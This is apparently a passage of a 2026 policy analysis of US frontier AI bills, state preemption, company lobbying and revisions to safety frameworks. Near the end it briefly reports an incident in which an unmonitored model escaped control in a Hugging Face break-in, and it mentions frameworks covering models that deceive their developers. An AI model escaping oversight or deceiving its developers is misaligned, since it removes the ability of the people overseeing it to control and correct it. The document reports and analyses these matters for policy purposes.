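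If a verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the planned response was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after again finding the danger imminent. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated one could be imprisoned for up to ten years. Several developers had promised in their frameworks to stop work on a sufficiently dangerous model, and the bill would let the government force them to.

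The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore not cite such a risk to issue another improvised order like the one against Fable 5. Companies would get a hearing, a time limit and access to a court in exchange for accepting a power that no state law contained.

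The revision won over several critics. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but backed the new bill, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan's list of supporters included no frontier developer, but this is only weak evidence of opposition, since a company might support a bill in private or wait for the final text.

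ARI was less satisfied, objecting that the preemption would now be permanent and that developers would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model justified the risk. The second objection is fair for most releases, because the Secretary could intervene only if the danger was catastrophic and imminent.

### What would happen to a stricter state audit rule

The July bill narrowed preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own use of AI.

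On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a further revision that would replace the clause with floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would remain in force.

The Massachusetts Senate proposed outside evaluations, a stricter requirement than any in the three existing state laws. This proposal shows how much these changes matter. The table compares what happens to it and to three other state rules.

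| State rule | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of dangerous abilities every 120 days | Blocked for three years, at least for models not yet released | Blocked permanently | Survives if more protective than the federal rule |
| Annual audit of whether a company follows its own framework | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked permanently | Probably displaced, since the federal rule does as much |
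| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Probably blocked for three years | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Public summaries of training data | Blocked for three years, according to Trahan's office | Survives unless the summaries concern catastrophic risk | Should survive on the same terms |

The July bill was therefore better than the June draft for most state laws but worse for state audits, which it would have blocked permanently. Its effect on a state ban on dangerous releases is unclear. Such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, so on a plain reading states could still have passed one. But the clause protecting state rules on AI use covers only rules that put no duties on developers over a model's release, and a company would surely cite that wording in court.

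States' whistleblower protections also fall outside the three subjects. That is fortunate, because the sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no federal protections, though the June draft included some.

The July bill's timing could also create a gap in enforcement. If the bill had become law on March 1, 2027, large developers would have had until March 1, 2028 to publish the frameworks it required, but the preemption clause had no delayed start. California could have lost its power to enforce companies' existing frameworks a year before the federal duty began, making those frameworks voluntary again for that year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked for state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

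Floor preemption would solve much of this problem, but it could be unclear whether a state rule is more protective than the federal one. A state might require fewer but much deeper audits than the federal law, and a developer could argue that the state rule was not more protective. Unless the final text includes a clear test for comparing the two, courts will have to create one.

### The Senate talks

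Three senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had pushed the 2025 moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist in the talks and another person familiar with them.

The senators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

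Cruz was therefore discussing a duty much like the one at the center of California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought in 2024. The power to block a release went further than SB 1047 and was closer to the licensing Sam Altman had suggested to Congress in 2023. A strict federal bill would resolve OpenAI's objection to state rules and much of Google's worry about California's competitiveness, so the companies' response to such a bill is a good test of how sincere those objections were.

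Requiring developers to design a model "with the goal" of preventing disasters could turn out to be weaker than requiring them to take reasonable care, since a careless company may have good intentions. The senators were also still arguing over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them. If the companies ran the tests alone, officials would have to decide whether to block a model largely on the word of the company that wanted to release it.

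On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

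### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic had set out its own terms in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposed law for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill. The proposed law would cover developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

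These developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation and issue regular risk reports. Governments could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Even then, it wanted preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. Dario Amodei had set a much weaker condition a year earlier, when he was willing to let a federal transparency standard supersede similar state laws.

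The condition is also specific enough to apply to the FRONTIER Act, which meets it only in part. The July bill includes independent evaluations and a power to block models, but it covers fewer models, and its penalties would weigh less on the biggest companies. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue $365 million, or about 0.7% of that revenue. Anthropic also listed AI that automates its own research as a separate catastrophic risk, but the bill does not. By its own standard, Anthropic should have opposed the July preemption clause. The November version largely removes the conflict because it would let states keep or pass stronger laws.

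Anthropic's position in the Senate talks is harder to judge. In October, the market news service Newsquawk relayed a report by the congressional news outlet Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Unnamed sources said the company wanted a requirement to disclose risks to the public and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".

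The first demand fits Anthropic's record well. If Congress overrode California's law without adding a federal disclosure rule, companies would have no legal duty in the United States to publish their frameworks. Anthropic was in effect asking Congress to keep the part of state law that most closely matched what companies already did voluntarily.

The second is awkward for Anthropic, which had said in June that governments should be able to block dangerous models. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic objected only to an open-ended power. After the Fable 5 decision, it had good reason to want limits like the one in the House bill, which requires the government to justify its order again every 90 days. But if it objected to any lasting power to stop a release, it had retreated from its own proposal and returned to something like its position on SB 1047, when it resisted most enforcement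 before a disaster.

One company appears to have delayed a bill that leaders of both parties were negotiating. Holding out for a better law can be reasonable, particularly when the federal law would replace state laws that already work. But the chance to pass any bill may disappear before the company gets the terms it wants.

The same month, a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 20 that the company, long seen as the developer that promoted safety, was on the defensive. Having a draft was not unusual, and the backlash doesn't show that the draft was weak, since some of Anthropic's critics think it wants too much regulation and others think it wants too little. The fairest way to judge the draft is by the condition Anthropic set in June, starting with which state laws the draft would have overridden and whether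 its federal duties were as strong as those the company had just proposed in public.

### What the other companies would accept

Nearly every large developer that has asked for preemption has also said it supports some kind of national standard. These developers differ on how much that standard should require.

| Company or group | Federal rules it has said it would accept | State laws it wants to override |
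|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests, disclosure and independent evaluation, with a government power to block or deter releases (June 2026) | Only those on subjects that a federal law at least as strong would cover |
| OpenAI | A voluntary partnership (March 2025); mandatory rules based on what models can do (September 2026) | State rules on frontier model security, for companies in the partnership (March 2025) |
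| Google | A national framework focused on national security, with testing protocols developed alongside industry (March 2025) | Those that affect frontier models |
| Meta | No new safety duties proposed in its March 2025 submission | Those that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Microsoft | No exchange proposed in its March 2025 submission | None named there, though a lobbyist acting for it and three other companies reportedly backed the 2025 moratorium |
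| CCIA | A national standard "calibrated for risk", without specific duties | State AI laws in general |

OpenAI has changed its position the most, and by September 2026 it was offering much more for a national standard than before. It is less clear what it would want in return. Its call for states to "raise the bar" suggests that it could accept a federal floor, which states could exceed. But in Massachusetts it asked legislators not to go beyond the standard that other states had set, and a federal floor would be of little use to a company that wants the same rules in every state.

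Google and Meta offered much less in their 2025 submissions, but these predate both the state laws and the House bills, so they are a poor guide to what either company would accept now. Microsoft's silence is even less informative. All three companies' frameworks do show that they could meet some of the proposed duties, so their main new burdens would be the outside verifier and the possibility of a government order.

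CCIA has made the most detailed economic case for preemption. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

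Even if the estimate is right, it is a weak argument for preempting frontier safety laws in particular. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. The July bill targeted three laws, which mostly bind a handful of developers and have little to do with whether an ordinary business adopts AI. Most of the projected savings would have to come from overriding other laws, which the bill would leave in place.

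CCIA has also continued to oppose individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. This request and the group's objections to annual audits in Massachusetts suggest that CCIA would resist strict duties even if they applied nationwide. A federal law that required audits and set only minimum standards, which states could exceed, would not give it uniform or light rules.

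By 2026, companies and trade groups mostly argued about which government should make the rules and how strict the rules should be. They seldom argued that their own frameworks made rules unnecessary, and none of the positions described here is a clear example of that substitution argument. But a preemption law with weak duties could have much the same result, since it would remove the states' power to enforce those frameworks.

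### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber has passed a frontier AI bill. In September, H.R. 9925 was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate negotiators had not agreed on a bill when Punchbowl reported on them in October, and as of November 29 Trahan had not released the full text of her floor preemption proposal.

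Unenacted bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which improves the prospects for floor preemption there. Such a bill would still need approval from the Senate and from a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

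## How the companies rewrote their frameworks while they lobbied

Because no federal law is in force, American developers' safety measures still depend heavily on their own frameworks. Voluntary promises can replace a law only if they last, and the companies have often rewritten theirs.

By July 2026, Anthropic was on the ninth version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in August 2026 it announced another rewrite. Several of these changes came at around the same time as a political fight over regulation.

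| Date | Revision | What the company was doing politically |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | It had cited version 1.0 to California legislators in July; Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29 |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models the next month |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 | It had proposed a voluntary federal partnership in place of state rules the month before |
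| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 | Trade groups that included Google had opposed SB 53, which Newsom signed a week later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 | It announced a $20 million gift to a group backing candidates who favor regulation the same month |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announced a rewrite | It asked California to strengthen SB 53 three days later, and opposed stricter evaluations in Massachusetts |

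Anthropic replaced its policy within three months of citing it to California legislators, and by early 2026 the company had dropped the policy's best-known promise. Legislators were weighing company policies as evidence when those policies could change soon afterward. The dates don't show that lobbying caused any of the revisions.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer covers persuasion, which the first version treated as a critical risk if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

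OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that even if society has to respond to persuasive AI, the company should still track the danger. Critics cited by Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI had made a mandatory test for disinformation risks optional.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, added a danger threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework, but a few months later it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to considering that risk.

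Google DeepMind's other revisions were mostly additions too. The second version covered models that deceive their developers (Google DeepMind, 2025). The fourth, published in April 2026, added lower thresholds that trigger some precautions before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

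*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the second version clearly better than the first, partly because it took seriously the danger of a misaligned model in use inside the company. But the review found that the new version did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and said little about how the company would respond to a critical model.

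OpenAI's leadership could still reject its safety group's advice. In its report for the Paris summit, OpenAI pointed to another check, a board committee created in May 2024 that can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied.

A framework can also weaken without any change to its text if the company stops paying people to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

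### Clauses about competitors

In the second version of its framework, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

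Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for something similar in an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 devoted an appendix to the subject, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Google DeepMind was the least specific, writing in its framework's second version that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Whether such a clause makes sense depends on the danger. If a competitor has published a model that will teach anyone to make a nerve agent, and nobody can recall it, a terrorist needs only that model. Strict safeguards on a second one would heavily burden its developer and protect few people.

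That reasoning fails for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model is a separate danger. If two companies each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%. If one company eliminated its own risk, the chance would fall to 2%, even if the other did nothing. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore stop it from relaxing its safeguards against loss of control, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

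### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) introduced the new version as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The company instead promised to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A developer in second place could keep training a model it considered dangerous without breaking such a promise.

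In exchange, Anthropic added more disclosure in version 3.0, which includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thus moved away from deciding in advance when it would stop and toward explaining its risks as it went along. This makes outside criticism easier but gives critics fewer commitments to hold the company to.

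In a statement to Business Insider relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic, which had published the first framework, attributed its decision to loosen it to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In 2023, supporters of frameworks had argued that voluntary commitments would help bring about regulation. Europe and California did have laws by the time of Anthropic's change, but neither required a developer to pause.

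Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic had always reserved the power for its board to amend the policy, and it used that power. But some critics say its employees had described the pause to them as a binding promise. If so, the company benefited from a reputation for having made a binding commitment when it had not.

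Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, make the best case for the revision by arguing that a company should publish commitments it means to honor and drop those it expects to break. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Both points seem right. The revision also confirms that Anthropic's earlier promise depended on conditions the company did not control.

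Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic says one of those updates changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a new threshold for AI that automates AI research. When thresholds change this often, an outsider who wants to know whether a model stayed below one also has to check whether the company changed it.

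### Whether companies kept the joint pledges

The White House commitments are easier to score because their text has not changed since 2023. In the study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, companies scored just over half on average, but scores varied widely. As a group, the companies were keeping some of their promises, but a legislator could not assume that a particular company was keeping a particular promise.

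The simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul pledge is whether a signatory published a safety framework, and several had not by December 2025. METR found that most published frameworks included conditions for halting development. But it counted them before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the finding may overstate how many developers now have a firm rule for stopping.

Neither measure handles revisions to the frameworks well. A researcher can record a failure if a company skips a test it promised, but not if the company deletes the promise first. Deleting it may even improve the company's score against its own framework. A fair comparison would grade each company against the strictest version it has published, and separately count every loosening.

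### The Astra pause and other delays

The best-documented case of a framework slowing a company down involves OpenAI's Astra model. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

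OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It separately halted some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributed that halt to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the framework.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These were real burdens, and OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of these three posts to avoid them.

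On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyberattack abilities. Less than four weeks had passed since the first warning, so the framework caused a short delay and a lot of extra security work.

OpenAI decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other safeguards for the attempts that the model didn't refuse. The 2023 framework had set a fixed risk score for release, but OpenAI now asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more room for judgment.

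The framework's thresholds triggered a pause for Astra, which had harmed nobody, but they had not prevented the earlier Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

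In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether that bar came from OpenAI's safety framework.

Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. On November 30, the company announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described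 the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic paused a release nine months after deleting its promise to pause, so a company can evidently hold back without having promised to. It can also delete a promise before keeping it becomes burdensome. The executives' judgment at the time seems to have mattered more than the framework's text.

### Is revision an argument for law or against it?

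One inference is that only law can bind a developer, because a company can rewrite its own rules when they become too burdensome. Anthropic and OpenAI now come close to saying this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken toward them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to require security measures and to help slow the most advanced development when safety lags.

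OpenAI later proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic cited the same problem in February, and a law covering every large developer would reduce it. This problem is also a strong argument against the claim that one company's voluntary framework makes such a law unnecessary.

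There is also good evidence for the opposite inference, that revision is a sign of learning and that fixed rules would have locked in mistakes. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, so its monitoring did not cover all of its testing. A 2024 law that copied its approach in detail would have had the same gap, and legislators might have taken a year or more to close it. Anthropic had warned California about this risk when it compared safety policies to wet clay.

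The learning argument explains some of the revisions much better than others. Google DeepMind's earlier thresholds and OpenAI's wider monitoring look like corrections. Anthropic also said that more than two years of experience had taught it about its policy's shortcomings, but it gave competition and weak regulation as its reasons for dropping the pause. Neither is a discovery about which safeguards work. If Anthropic had found that pausing did not make anyone safer, that would have been a reason to keep such a rule out of law, but finding that a company would lose too much by pausing alone is closer to a reason for requiring pauses by law.

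A law could also require adequate safeguards before a developer trains or releases a dangerous model and let a regulator update the tests, so the law itself wouldn't have to specify every detail. The regulator might still be slow or make mistakes. Legislators also weaken laws, as New York's did when they amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, but they have to do so by a public vote, and a developer cannot change a law alone.

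### What a duty to explain changes adds

By the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, SB 53 already required developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. The requirement could not have prevented this, because a company can comply by explaining the change. Anthropic had published its reasons anyway. The requirement matters more for a company that would prefer to remove a commitment quietly. It also gives legislators a dated record of what a developer used to consider necessary. A knowingly false justification could violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

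Companies can limit how much of their voluntary policy this duty covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

The separation is partly reasonable, because it lets OpenAI promise more than the law requires without risking a fine. But it probably also lets OpenAI loosen those extra promises without justifying the change to California. OpenAI attributed its Astra pause to the Preparedness Framework, so California could enforce a similar pause only if the governance framework contained the same rule.
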